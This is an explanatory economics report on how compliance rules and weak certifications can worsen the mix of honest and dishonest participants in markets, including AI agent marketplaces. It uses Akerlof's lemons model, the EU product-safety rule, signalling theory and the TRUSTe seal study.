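# Oversight rules that drive honest participants out and leave harmful ones behind

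## What does it mean for a rule to drive out the honest?

An online marketplace starts requiring identity papers and safety documents from every seller. Careful small sellers close their shops because the paperwork costs more than their few orders bring in, while fraudsters fill in the forms with invented details and stay.

Those rules were meant to reduce the share of cheats, but they increased it. The same can happen wherever rules bind people or firms who are free to leave. In this report, a participant is any person, firm or AI agent (software that acts for someone with little direction) that trades or contributes in a market or on a platform. An honest participant would deliver what it promises and tries to follow the rules. An exploiter gains by deceiving or harming others and follows rules only as far as it must. The mix is the share of exploiters among the participants who remain.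 An oversight regime is a set of rules together with the checks, penalties and appeals that enforce them. A participant's compliance cost is the money, time or business it gives up to meet a rule.

Half of the opening story has a real counterpart. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect on 13 December 2024, requires a "responsible person", in effect a compliance representative, inside the EU or Northern Ireland. The BBC's *Etsy to make it easier for GB sellers to reject NI orders* describes this as a particular challenge for small British firms selling directly to consumers there. According to ChannelX's *Etsy Northern Ireland block coming* (2024), micro-businesses on the craft marketplace Etsy could not afford a representative for one or two odd sales, so Etsy promised them a way to stop offering goods to Northern Ireland. Craft Industry Alliance's *Selling physical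 products to the E.U. is about to get a lot harder* reports that representatives charged from $100 to thousands of dollars a year. Sophie Cooke, a hat-maker who sells partly through Etsy, had EU customers until the rule came in, and the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Small businesses call for clearer comms and practical guidance* mentions her fear of "profiteering" by companies offering the service. It is much harder to establish whether fraudsters stayed and so became a larger share of sellers.

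### Akerlof's used cars

The theory starts from a market with no checks. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example was used cars. A bad one is called a "lemon" in American slang.

Three used cars are worth 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 to their owners. Buyers value each car a fifth more, at 1,200, 2,400 and 3,600, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell the cars apart and know only their average value, so they offer 2,400 for each. The owner of the best car wants at least 3,000 and withdraws it. The remaining two are worth an average of 1,800 to buyers, who lower their offer to that amount. The second owner wants 2,000 and withdraws too. Only the worst car sells, for between 1,000 and 1,200. That sale creates 200 of value, compared with 1,200 if all three cars had sold.

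Nobody in this example lies. The good cars disappear because their owners cannot prove their quality, and each withdrawal lowers the price buyers offer for the rest. In Akerlof's own version, this continues until no cars are sold. He assumes that quality is spread evenly between zero and two units and that buyers value each car at 1.5 times what it is worth to its owner. At any price p that leaves some cars off the market, only owners who value their cars below p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Buyers would therefore overpay at any price.

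Such a market does not always collapse, though. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), a set of university lecture notes, describes a market where good cars are worth $1,600 to their owners and $2,000 to buyers, while lemons are worth $800 to their owners and $1,000 to buyers. If four cars in ten are lemons, the average car is worth $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough to keep the good cars on sale. If half are lemons, the average falls to $1,500 and the owners of good cars stop selling.

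Economists call this adverse selection, which means that the terms of a market attract or keep the worse participants more than the better ones. In the car market, the price buyers offer has this effect. Akerlof's discussion of health insurance is closer to the problem with rules. An insurer that raises its premium charges everyone the increase, but healthy people have the least reason to pay it. They drop out, the average customer becomes sicker, and the insurer has to raise the premium again. Akerlof cited a 1956 survey in which hospital cover fell from 63% of people aged 45 to 54 to 31% of those over 65. He said only that the statistics did not contradict his account, and he was right to be cautious, because people who retire also lose the group insurance that comes with a job. Compliance costs raise the same worry about rules, because everyone faces the same demand and the participants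 one would most like to keep may be the most willing to leave.

Akerlof counted licensing among the remedies, along with guarantees and brand names, because a licence helps buyers tell good from bad. In an example from Autor's notes, paintings are worth between nothing and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, who cannot tell good paintings from bad ones. Without appraisals, nothing sells. If appraisals are free and trustworthy, practically every owner gets one, because buyers assume the worst of any painting without one. If an appraisal costs $5,000, only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners reach the market, because the gain from selling a cheaper one does not cover the fee. The owners of cheaper paintings cannot sell, even though they have done nothing wrong. Yet the market is still far better off than it was without appraisals, so the absence of some honest sellers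 does not prove that a check has done harm.

### Telling a harmful rule from a useless one

A market can be full of cheats for different reasons. In Akerlof's car market, good sellers leave because nobody checks quality, so more checking solves the problem if it is accurate and cheap enough.

A rule can also fail without changing who takes part. Exploiters ignore or evade it, honest participants put up with it, and the mix of the two stays the same. Something like this may have happened on Temu, a large online marketplace. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025), the European Commission reported on a mystery-shopping exercise and concluded that shoppers there were very likely to come across non-compliant goods, such as baby toys and small electronics. If so, EU product rules were not keeping these goods off Temu, but that doesn't show that the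 rules caused them to be there.

A rule drives out the honest only when the mix is worse with the rule than it would have been without it. Roughly, that requires honest participants to leave or stay away at a higher rate than exploiters do. The number of exploiters may even fall. Suppose a marketplace has 90 honest sellers and 10 exploiters, and a new rule removes 4 of the exploiters and 50 of the honest sellers. Six exploiters among 46 sellers make 13%, up from 10%. A buyer who picks a seller at random is now more likely to meet a cheat, although fewer cheats are about. (Someone who cares only about the total number of victims might still call that progress.)

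One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine repealing the rule. Repealing a rule that was merely useless would save everyone some paperwork but leave the mix of honest and dishonest sellers unchanged. If the rule was driving out honest sellers, repeal should raise their share, at least once they have had time to come back. This matters because when cheating persists after a new rule, people usually call for a stricter one. A stricter rule may help if the old one was too weak, but it can push out more honest sellers if compliance costs were already driving them out.

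The product-safety rule shows how hard it is to tell whether a rule has worsened the mix of sellers. In a 2025 check of online listings across the EU, 48% of those examined, 829 in all, lacked some or all of the manufacturer details the regulation requires, and 25% showed none, according to the Spanish Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030's *Resumen informe UE SWEEP 2025*. Non-compliant listings stayed up after conscientious hat-makers had withdrawn, which looks much like the opening story. But a missing postal address can be carelessness, and the inspectors counted listings, not fraudsters. To show that the rule worsened the mix, someone would have to count honest sellers and exploiters before and after it, both in this market and in a similar one that the rule did not cover.

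A harmful rule can also set off the decay that Akerlof described. Suppose that in Autor's car market 65 cars are good and 35 are lemons. Buyers will pay $1,650, and everyone sells. Then a new paperwork rule leads 20 owners of good cars to leave. Lemons now make up 44% of the remaining cars, so buyers will pay only about $1,560. The other 45 owners of good cars didn't mind the paperwork, but they leave because of the lower price. Someone who saw the market only afterwards would attribute the loss of good cars to hidden quality and might well recommend more paperwork.

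### Who is there, and how they behave

Adverse selection concerns who is in the market. Moral hazard occurs when the same participant behaves worse because others cannot easily observe what it does, as when a fully insured driver grows careless about where to park. The two need different treatment because compulsory insurance stops healthy people from dropping out but does not make anyone more careful. Akerlof distinguished them in a footnote, writing that moral hazard in the strict sense hurts public and private insurers alike, whereas adverse selection gives public schemes an advantage.

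For an oversight regime the trouble is that both kinds of change show up in the same statistic. Return to the marketplace with 90 honest sellers and 10 exploiters, and assume that all make equally many sales, that exploiters cheat in half of theirs, and that every cheated buyer complains. Complaints then run at 5 per hundred sales. A new rule arrives, and complaints fall by about half. At least three histories fit:

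| What happened after the rule | Honest sellers | Exploiters | How often exploiters cheat | Complaints per hundred sales | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the exploiters left | 90 | 5 | 1 sale in 2 | 2.6 | 5% |
| Everyone stayed, and exploiters grew more careful | 90 | 10 | 1 sale in 4 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Half the honest sellers left, and exploiters grew much more careful | 45 | 10 | 1 sale in 7 | 2.6 | 18% |

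An operator who watches only complaints would report the same success in all three cases. The cases differ once enforcement slackens and exploiters go back to cheating in half their sales. Complaints stay at 2.6 if half the exploiters had left, and return to 5 if everyone had stayed. If half the honest sellers had left, complaints rise to about 9, well above the level that prompted the rule.

Following individual sellers over time can separate these histories. If sellers who were present throughout now draw fewer complaints than they used to, their behaviour has changed. Selection has helped the rule if the sellers who left had worse records than those who stayed, and hurt it if they had better ones. This method still depends on accurate records, and a skilled exploiter may have a clean one.

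### Leaving, hiding and never joining

Leaving is the most visible response to a rule, but it is often partial. The British sellers who refused orders from Northern Ireland kept their shops and their other customers, so a count of closed accounts would have missed them. Leaving is also not always permanent. Craft Industry Alliance recalls that some sellers stopped serving EU customers when the EU changed its tax rules for digital goods in 2015, and that Etsy eventually began collecting and paying the tax for sellers. The alliance thought Etsy and eBay were unlikely to take on the role of responsible person in the same way, because it carries legal liability.

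Other participants stay and hide. An exploiter can open a new account under another name or move its deals off the platform. Honest participants also hide, for instance by carrying on without the required documents, and an inspector who finds them will record a violation that looks just like an exploiter's. Still others become more cautious. Honest sellers drop the product line most likely to attract an inspection, and exploiters cheat less often or less crudely.

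People who never join are the hardest to see. A seller who reads the requirements and gives up leaves no closed account or last sale, and nobody can survey people whose names were never on a list. Non-entry can still change the mix of sellers as much as a mass departure. Suppose that in the same marketplace of 90 honest sellers and 10 exploiters, a fifth of each group leaves every year for ordinary reasons, and 18 honest newcomers and 2 exploiters replace them. A new rule then halves the number of honest newcomers to 9 and changes nothing else. The number of honest sellers falls each year until it settles at 45, and exploiters end up as 18% of the market. The rule has produced the same mix as if half the honest sellers had quit, without causing any seller to leave.

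Some rules almost guarantee that any harm will come largely from keeping newcomers out. The EU product-safety regulation exempted products already on sale before 13 December 2024, Craft Industry Alliance notes, so its burden fell on new products, and much of any harm would be products that makers never offered. Detecting this requires comparing how many newcomers enter before and after the rule, ideally with a similar market as a control. In the extreme case, a whole market is missing. Autor suggests that adverse selection may have kept insurance against a low lifetime income from ever existing.

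### AI agents and the places that trade them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks or makes deals for someone with little step-by-step direction. Definitions differ, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted only systems that work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, act on the world through tools as well as conversing, and handle loosely worded tasks. An agent marketplace is a place where people or software can list, choose, and use or pay for AI agents or tools for them. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced such a section of its software catalogue in July 2025 (AWS, 2025). Within a year it had passed 3,400 listings, according to *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026), an article from a series produced jointly with AWS. Companies can give an AI agent a budget and let it buy some products there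 without anyone's approval (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026). The cryptocurrency exchange OKX has a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle the payments (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for businesses. Each listing normally still has a supplier, a person or firm that decides whether to list, stay or leave. Suppliers already face checks. A single security review can cover 50 to 60 requirements, the head of the compliance firm Drata told Shao, and doing one by hand has meant weeks of correspondence.

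## When does a rule make the mix of participants worse?

A supplier deciding whether to stay in a market under a new rule compares what it expects to earn there with the best it could do elsewhere, which economists call its outside option. This comparison differs between honest participants and exploiters, and a simple model of it shows which group a rule will push out faster.

An honest participant earns the market price, minus its compliance cost and the expected cost of wrongful penalties, which is the size of a penalty times the chance of receiving one by mistake. An exploiter earns the same price, since buyers cannot tell it from anyone else, plus whatever it gains by cheating. It has to spend money faking compliance, and it risks getting caught. The detection rate is the chance that inspectors catch and penalise an exploiter in a given period. Each participant stays if it earns more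 than it would by leaving, and the mix worsens if honest participants leave at a higher rate than exploiters.

### A worked example

Suppose a market has 80 honest participants and 20 exploiters. The price is 10, and cheating brings in another 5. In both groups, what participants could earn elsewhere is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so 60% of a group stays if its payoff is 6, and everyone stays if it is 10 or more. Without a rule, honest participants earn 10 and exploiters earn 15, so everyone stays.

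Now the operator introduces a rule with a penalty of 20. Honest participants spend 3 on complying, while exploiters spend 1 on forged documents. Inspectors catch 20% of the exploiters and wrongly penalise 5% of the honest participants.

| | Honest participant | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from cheating | 0 | +5 |
| Complying, or faking it | −3 | −1 |
| Expected penalty | −1 (5% of 20) | −4 (20% of 20) |
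| Payoff | 6 | 10 |
| Number who stay | 48 of 80 | 20 of 20 |

Exploiters were 20 in 100 and are now 20 in 68, so the mix has gone from 20% to 29%.

This happens even though the rule reduces each exploiter's payoff by 5 and each honest participant's by only 4. Exploiters had been earning 5 more than everyone else, so after the loss they still did at least as well as they would have in their best alternative. An honest participant with an outside option of 7 had been only 3 better off staying, so the loss of 4 made them leave.

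### How many exploiters must inspectors catch?

Because outside options are alike in the two groups, equal fractions stay when the two payoffs are equal. The price appears in both payoffs and cancels out, which leaves

break-even detection rate = wrongful-penalty rate + (gain from cheating + compliance cost − cost of faking) ÷ penalty

In the example, this rate is 5% + (5 + 3 − 1) ÷ 20, or 40%. At that rate, an exploiter's payoff falls to 6, the same as an honest participant's. Twelve exploiters stay alongside the 48 honest participants, so exploiters again make up 20% of participants. Any lower rate makes the mix worse. At 30%, inspectors are six times as likely to penalise an exploiter as an honest participant, but 16 of the 64 remaining participants are exploiters, or 25%.

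A heavier penalty lowers the break-even rate but drives out more honest participants. With a penalty of 40, the rate drops to 22.5%, honest participants lose an average of 2 to wrongful penalties, and only 40 of them stay.

The formula also assumes that a penalty costs both groups the same amount. Suppose instead that an exploiter can abandon a banned account and open another for 5, while an honest participant with a real name and real customers still loses 20. Even if inspectors caught every exploiter in every period, each exploiter would earn 10 + 5 − 1 − 5 = 9, while an honest participant would earn 6, so no detection rate would be high enough to remove the exploiters' advantage.

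These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumption about outside options. Exploiters can often cheat elsewhere too. If their alternatives therefore ran evenly from 0 to 15, a payoff of 10 would keep only two-thirds of them. The original rule would then raise the mix to just 22%, and the break-even detection rate would be 25%. Applying the model to a real market requires knowing where its cheats would go next, which is usually harder to find out than the size of the fine.

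### Penalties that fall on the innocent

In the first period of the rule, before anyone has left, inspectors penalise 4 honest participants (5% of 80) and 4 exploiters (20% of 20). Half the penalties are wrongful, even though each honest participant has only a 1 in 20 chance of being penalised, because honest participants outnumber exploiters four to one. The wrongful share is larger when exploiters are rarer. With 95 honest participants and 5 exploiters, the same inspectors would penalise almost five honest participants for each exploiter they caught.

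The innocent share of penalties is a poor measure of whether a rule is driving out honest participants, because it can fall as they leave. Once 32 honest participants have left the original market, inspectors penalise 2.4 of the remaining 48 in an average period, along with 4 exploiters. The innocent share has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, and an operator might well report that accuracy had improved. But inspectors make as many mistakes per honest participant as before, and the share has fallen only because fewer honest participants remain.

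The measure can mislead in the other direction too. If detection rises to 60% in the market of 95 honest participants and 5 exploiters, inspectors penalise 4.75 honest participants and 3 exploiters, so most penalties are wrongful. But 57 honest participants and only one exploiter stay, so the rule cuts the share of exploiters from 5% to under 2%, even though it is unfair to many people.

A rule can make the mix worse even without wrongful penalties. If inspectors in the original example never made a mistake, honest participants would earn 7, and 56 of them would stay along with all 20 exploiters. Compliance costs alone would still raise the exploiters' share to 26%. The effect on the mix depends on the rule's total cost to each honest participant and on how many of them are close enough to leaving that this cost would drive them out.

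### When buyers react

So far the price has stayed at 10, but buyers who meet more exploiters will eventually pay less. Suppose a purchase from an honest participant is worth 12.5 to the buyer, a purchase from an exploiter is worth nothing, and buyers pay the average value. The price is then 12.5 times the honest share, which gives the original price of 10 when 80% of participants are honest.

After the first departures, the honest share is about 71% and the price drops to 8.8. Some of the 48 honest participants who had tolerated the rule now leave because the price is too low, as do a few exploiters. The price keeps falling, by less each time, and settles at about 8.5. By then, roughly 36 honest participants and 17 exploiters remain, so exploiters make up 32% of participants.

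This market is also fragile. Compliance and wrongful penalties together cost an honest participant 4, so none will stay at a price below that. Suppose a scandal frightens buyers and the price falls to 4.5. Only 4 honest participants stay, along with 9 exploiters. Once buyers learn this, they will pay no more than 3.8, so the remaining honest participants leave, the price falls to zero, and the exploiters leave too. The same happens after any shock that takes the price below about 4.7. Without the rule, the market would have recovered fully from the same scandal, provided that those who left were willing to return. At 4.5, 36 honest participants and 19 exploiters would have stayed, and buyers would have raised their offer to about 8.2, starting the recovery.

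How often inspectors catch exploiters decides which way all this goes:

| Detection rate | Price | Honest participants | Exploiters | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 5% | none | 0 | 0 | market collapses |
| 20% | 8.5 | 36 | 17 | 32% |
| 40% | 10 | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 58 | 6.5 | 10% |

At 5%, inspectors penalise exploiters no more often than honest participants, and the market unravels without any scandal. At 60%, the price rises, which keeps ten honest participants who would have left at a price of 10. It also keeps two or three exploiters, because they earn the higher price too.

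Even at 60%, though, an honest participant keeps only 7.2 after paying for the rule, compared with 10 when there was no rule. Buyers gain nothing either, because in this example they always pay exactly what the average purchase is worth. Improving the mix can therefore cost more than the harm it prevents. The finance economist Jonathan Berk makes a similar argument about licensed professions in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018). He argues that prices already fall when charlatans are in the market, and that standards that force them out reduce competition and raise prices. Berk's research also found that telling consumers how good practitioners are can leave them worse off. The argument is strongest where buyers have a fair idea of how common cheats are, because a buyer who expects one seller in five to be a cheat, and faces one in three, pays too much.

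One participant's decision can affect another's even when no money is involved. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models communities whose members care about what others post. Each member posts at some point on a scale, such as left to right in politics, and enjoys posts within a certain range. Members join if enough of what others post falls within their range, and leave if it doesn't. If the platform filters nothing, a member who dislikes unwelcome posts as much as they enjoy welcome ones needs at least half the posts to be welcome. A member who dislikes them three times as much needs at least three-quarters.

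Departures can then lead to more departures. For example, a community might have 70 ordinary members and 30 spammers who will tolerate anything. Twenty of the ordinary members will stay only if at least 75% of posts are welcome, twenty need 65% and thirty need 55%. Welcome posts make up 70%, so the first twenty leave. That lowers the share to about 62%, so the next twenty leave. The share is then 50%, and the last thirty leave too. Removing the 30 spammers at the start would have kept all 70 ordinary members. Dwork and colleagues showed more generally that a well-chosen limit on posts can sustain a large community where almost nobody would take part without one. But they assume that moderators remove exactly the people whose posts fall outside the limit, and that complying places no burden on anyone else. The worked example shows how much the result depends on those two assumptions.

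### Minimum standards

The classic economic case for keeping out poor suppliers comes from Leland's 1979 article *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, which took up Akerlof's problem of hidden quality. Leland showed that quality tends to deteriorate quite generally in markets with this problem. He found that a minimum standard, such as a professional licence, helps in a number of cases, though some ideal arrangement would usually do better.

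Barring the worst participants can bring better ones in, as a variation on Akerlof's used-car example shows. In his example, car quality is spread evenly from zero to two, buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, and no cars sell. Suppose an inspector, at no charge and without error, bars the worst third of the cars, those with quality below two-thirds. The remaining cars are worth an average of 1⅓ to their owners and 2 to buyers. A price of 2 is just enough to persuade the owner of the very best car to sell, so all the remaining cars come to market.

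If the inspector sets a stricter standard and bars every car below 1, half the cars sell instead of two-thirds, and buyers would gladly have bought the additional cars turned away. But the price rises from 2 to 2.25, so the sellers who still qualify are better off. This fits Leland's warning that a profession that sets its own standards will probably set them too high. In the exit model's terms, established participants may favour a compliance cost that they can bear and newcomers cannot, whether or not it helps buyers.

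In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger reexamined Leland's analysis and agreed that hidden quality is a general problem. But Metzger found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so the existence of a lemons market is not enough to justify one. Several of Leland's stronger conclusions fail if suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by not working elsewhere) fall with quality instead of rising. The best suppliers are the first to leave when the price drops or a rule becomes tiresome if they also have the best outside options, but they may be the last to leave if they are specialists whose skills are worth little elsewhere.

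According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, licensing can be beneficial where good quality is cheap to provide, but Leland accepted that certification would probably do better. Under certification, buyers can see who has met the standard, and other suppliers can keep trading. Licensing shuts those suppliers out, including honest ones for whom the paperwork is not worth the trouble.

### What mistakes do to the reason for complying

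The model has also treated honesty as fixed. An honest participant who earns 6, and sees exploiters earning 10, might reconsider.

Legal scholars have studied how court errors affect the temptation to break the law. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) associates one strand of this work with Png (1986) and with Polinsky and Shavell (1989). In that strand, people either comply with a law or break it, and courts sometimes judge them wrongly. Breaking the law becomes more attractive when courts let the guilty off, but also when they punish the innocent, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending.

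In the worked example, a participant who switches from complying to cheating gains 5 and saves 2 on paperwork, a total of 7. The chance of a penalty rises from 5% to 20%, which adds 3 to the average penalty. Anyone willing to cheat is therefore better off cheating until detection reaches 40%, the same break-even rate as before. A rule with a lower detection rate gives honest participants two bad options, leaving or staying and becoming exploiters, and both make the mix worse. Cutting wrongful penalties from 5% to zero would lower the break-even rate to 35%, so fewer mistakes help only modestly in this case.

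Other work, including Calfee and Craswell's, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that error can make people too careful. The conclusions differ because people have different choices. A driver, for example, can choose how fast to travel but may not know what speed a court would call "reasonable". Driving a little more slowly reduces the chance of being held liable for the whole cost of an accident, so the driver may well slow down more than safety warrants. Uncertainty can also make drivers less careful than they should be. If slowing down costs the driver $4 and prevents $6 of expected harm, it is worth doing, but a driver who has only an even chance of being held liable saves just $3 and won't bother. Schwartz reports that people usually take too much care unless courts vary a great deal in their views.

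Grady and Kahan disputed this. In Kahan's example, someone builds a ten-foot fence to stop cricket balls, and a court mistakenly requires eleven feet. If the owner is liable only for the balls the extra foot would have stopped, the owner has no reason to build higher, because the extra foot costs more than the harm it would prevent. Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts often hold a careless party liable for all the harm when they cannot work out which part the missing care would have prevented.

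Who leaves a market depends a good deal on whether taking care reduces the risk of a wrongful penalty. Suppose an honest participant can spend an extra 0.5 on records and so cut that risk from 5% to 1%. The records save 0.8 in expected penalties, the payoff rises from 6 to 6.3, and 50 honest participants stay instead of 48, though they take more care than the rule was meant to require. If an automated filter misreads a seller's photographs at random, taking care doesn't help, and the seller must either accept the penalties or leave. Exploiters can also spend money on avoiding penalties, and may be better at it.

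Schwartz wrote that all this analysis was much less useful than it might have been, because nobody had good evidence on how often such mistakes occur or how people respond to them.

### Who finds the test cheaper?

In the worked example, the paperwork puts a burden of 3 on an honest participant and 1 on an exploiter. It therefore discourages honest participants more, and only the inspections help. A better test would be easier for honest participants to meet than for exploiters. Economists call this screening when the less informed side sets the test, and signalling when the better informed side volunteers proof.

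Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out how large the difference in cost has to be. In his model, employers cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one that produces 1 and one that produces 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

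If that level is 1.5 units, less productive workers would pay 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. More productive workers would pay 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, which economists call a separating outcome. Any level between 1 and 2 has this result. Below 1, both groups get the education, and above 2, neither does. In both cases, employers can't tell the groups apart and must pay everyone the average, which is called a pooling outcome. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice at any level, so no level would separate them. The requirement that each extra unit of education cost the more productive group less is known as the single-crossing condition.

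Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) applied the same idea to insurance, where the insurer screens customers by offering a choice of policies. Suppose careful drivers have a 10% chance of an accident and reckless drivers 40%. Paying the first $200 of any claim costs a careful driver $20 on average and a reckless one $80. The insurer can separate the two groups without inspecting anyone's driving by offering $50 off the premium to drivers who agree to pay that $200. If we ignore how much each driver dislikes risk, the careful drivers will take the offer and the reckless ones will keep full cover.

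When AI agents advertise their skills to one another, a credential separates reliable agents from unreliable ones if it costs a reliable agent no more than the extra income from being recognised as reliable (the premium), and costs an unreliable agent more than that (Mittal, 2026, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*). The paperwork in the worked example can't meet this condition. It costs an honest participant 3, while an exploiter can fake the documents for 1, so any premium that covers the honest participant's cost also covers the exploiter's.

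When no credential exists, reliable agents in Mittal's model can withdraw for the same reason that owners of good cars do in Akerlof's. Unreliable agents stay as long as buyers will pay them more, even knowing their quality is bad, than they could earn elsewhere. Mittal assumes that reliable agents have alternatives at least as good as those of unreliable agents. This seems plausible if reliability means competence, but less so if it means honesty, since a skilled fraudster may have excellent prospects elsewhere.

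Spence's workers and Mittal's agents can decline the credential and keep trading at a lower price. A compulsory rule removes that choice, so it must meet a harder condition. If honest participants and exploiters have similar alternatives, compliance must cost exploiters more than it costs honest participants, by at least the amount exploiters gain from cheating. In the worked example, the difference needed to be at least 5 but was only 1.

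Even a test that sorts people perfectly can leave everyone worse off. Raising the required education from 1.1 units to 1.9 would still separate Spence's two groups, but the more productive workers would spend more on education for the same wage, and nobody would gain. If the groups are equally large, everyone could earn 1.5 without any test. With one, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend at least 0.5 on education, so neither group is better off and both are usually worse off.

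### When the careful are keener to stay

In Akerlof's account of health insurance, a higher premium drives out healthy people. But some people buy insurance because they are cautious, and cautious people also tend to look after themselves. *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (Hemenway, 1992) presented survey evidence that people with motor liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive, and more likely to look after their health in other ways. Economists now usually call this advantageous selection, because the market's terms attract better participants more than worse ones.

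Raising the cost of taking part then has the opposite effect on the mix. In a model by de Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, reckless people take few precautions and don't much want insurance, but low premiums tempt them to buy it. Premiums are low because so many of the other customers are careful. A tax on insurance drives the reckless away first, and it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. (The result requires that insurers have administrative costs, such as processing claims.)

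The exit model can produce the same reversal. Suppose honest participants have spent years building a reputation and clientele in this market, so their outside options range from 0 to 5, while exploiters can use their methods anywhere and have outside options from 0 to 15. The operator charges everyone a flat fee of 4. Honest participants still earn 6, so all 80 stay. Exploiters earn 11, so about 15 of the 20 stay. The share of exploiters falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the operator inspects nobody.

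Nobody can tell from theory alone which kind of selection to expect. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry looked at five kinds of insurance in the United States: life insurance, private health insurance, annuities, long-term care insurance, and Medigap, which supplements the public scheme for the elderly. In all five, people who took risks, or did little to reduce them, were less likely to hold the insurance. But the more cautious people who bought it were lower-risk customers in some markets and higher-risk customers in others. An annuity, for instance, pays an income for life, so a cautious person who lives long is an expensive customer. De Donder and Hindriks point out in *Does Propitious Selection Explain Why Riskier People Buy Less Insurance?* that even if cautious people want more insurance, they don't necessarily end up with more, because that also depends on what insurers offer.

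The British craft sellers who stopped taking orders from Northern Ireland had little to lose, because those orders were a small part of their business. A seller with most of its customers in Northern Ireland would have had a strong reason to pay for a representative. How much honest participants lose by leaving may therefore vary more between markets than the rule itself does.

### Conditions for a worse mix

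The model gives a set of conditions to check for in a real market. Each makes a rule more likely to worsen the mix of participants, and several together make this very likely.

- Many honest participants have thin margins or good alternatives, so that a small extra cost decides whether they stay.
- Exploiters earn a good deal more from this market than they could elsewhere, which lets them absorb the cost of the rule.
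- Faking compliance costs less than complying.
- The detection rate exceeds the wrongful-penalty rate by too little. With similar outside options, the difference between the two rates, times the penalty, has to exceed the gain from cheating plus whatever an exploiter saves by faking compliance.
- Exploiters can shrug off a penalty, for example by returning under a new name, and honest participants can't.
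- Wrongful penalties strike in ways that no amount of care by an honest participant would prevent.
- Buyers or other participants respond to the worse mix by paying less or leaving, so that the first departures cause more.

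## Why can weak checks attract the untrustworthy?

The rule in the worked example raised the share of exploiters because it burdened honest participants heavily and caught few cheats. A rule that requires very little can have a similar effect. If almost anyone can get a badge of trustworthiness, the people who most want one may be those with something to hide. And if nobody punishes cheating, cheats can undercut honest rivals, who then have to leave or start cheating too.

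### A seal that was easy to get

From the late 1990s, an organisation called TRUSTe let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. Its founding companies preferred private certification to government regulation, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings of about 500,000 of the most popular websites, according to a large US internet provider. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, used software that gave each web form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed. The software also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned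 for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's rating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

At the same rate as other sites, TRUSTe would have had about 23 untrustworthy members instead of 50. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. Among sites with web forms or downloads, the link between the seal and a bad rating was weaker but still statistically significant.

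A seal attracts the wrong sites when it costs everyone the same but is worth more to exploiters. Suppose it costs 3. A well-known shop gains only 2 from it, because its customers already trust it, so it doesn't apply. A site that makes money by collecting strangers' email addresses gains 5, so it does. Spence's single-crossing condition isn't met here, because the exploiter pays no more than anyone else.

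By Edelman's test, a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

Visitors should eventually learn this, and then nobody would pay for the seal. Edelman suggested that some visitors learn slowly, so dubious sites can join later and exploit the reputation that respectable early members built. The membership lists fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers all members, including those outside the list of popular sites.) But Edelman had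 no ratings from the 1990s, so he applied recent ones to the old lists. A bad site from 1998 that had since disappeared might not have counted as bad, which would exaggerate the rise.

### Why the stricter seal did better

BBBOnLine was the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, a long-established American network for business self-regulation. An applicant for its privacy seal had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Evaluators worked near the businesses they assessed. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and on complaints from users.

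TRUSTe also seldom acted on those complaints. Edelman reports that it had withdrawn two seals in ten years, and that it concluded none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. He gives no count of withdrawals for BBBOnLine, so the two programs can't be compared on that measure.

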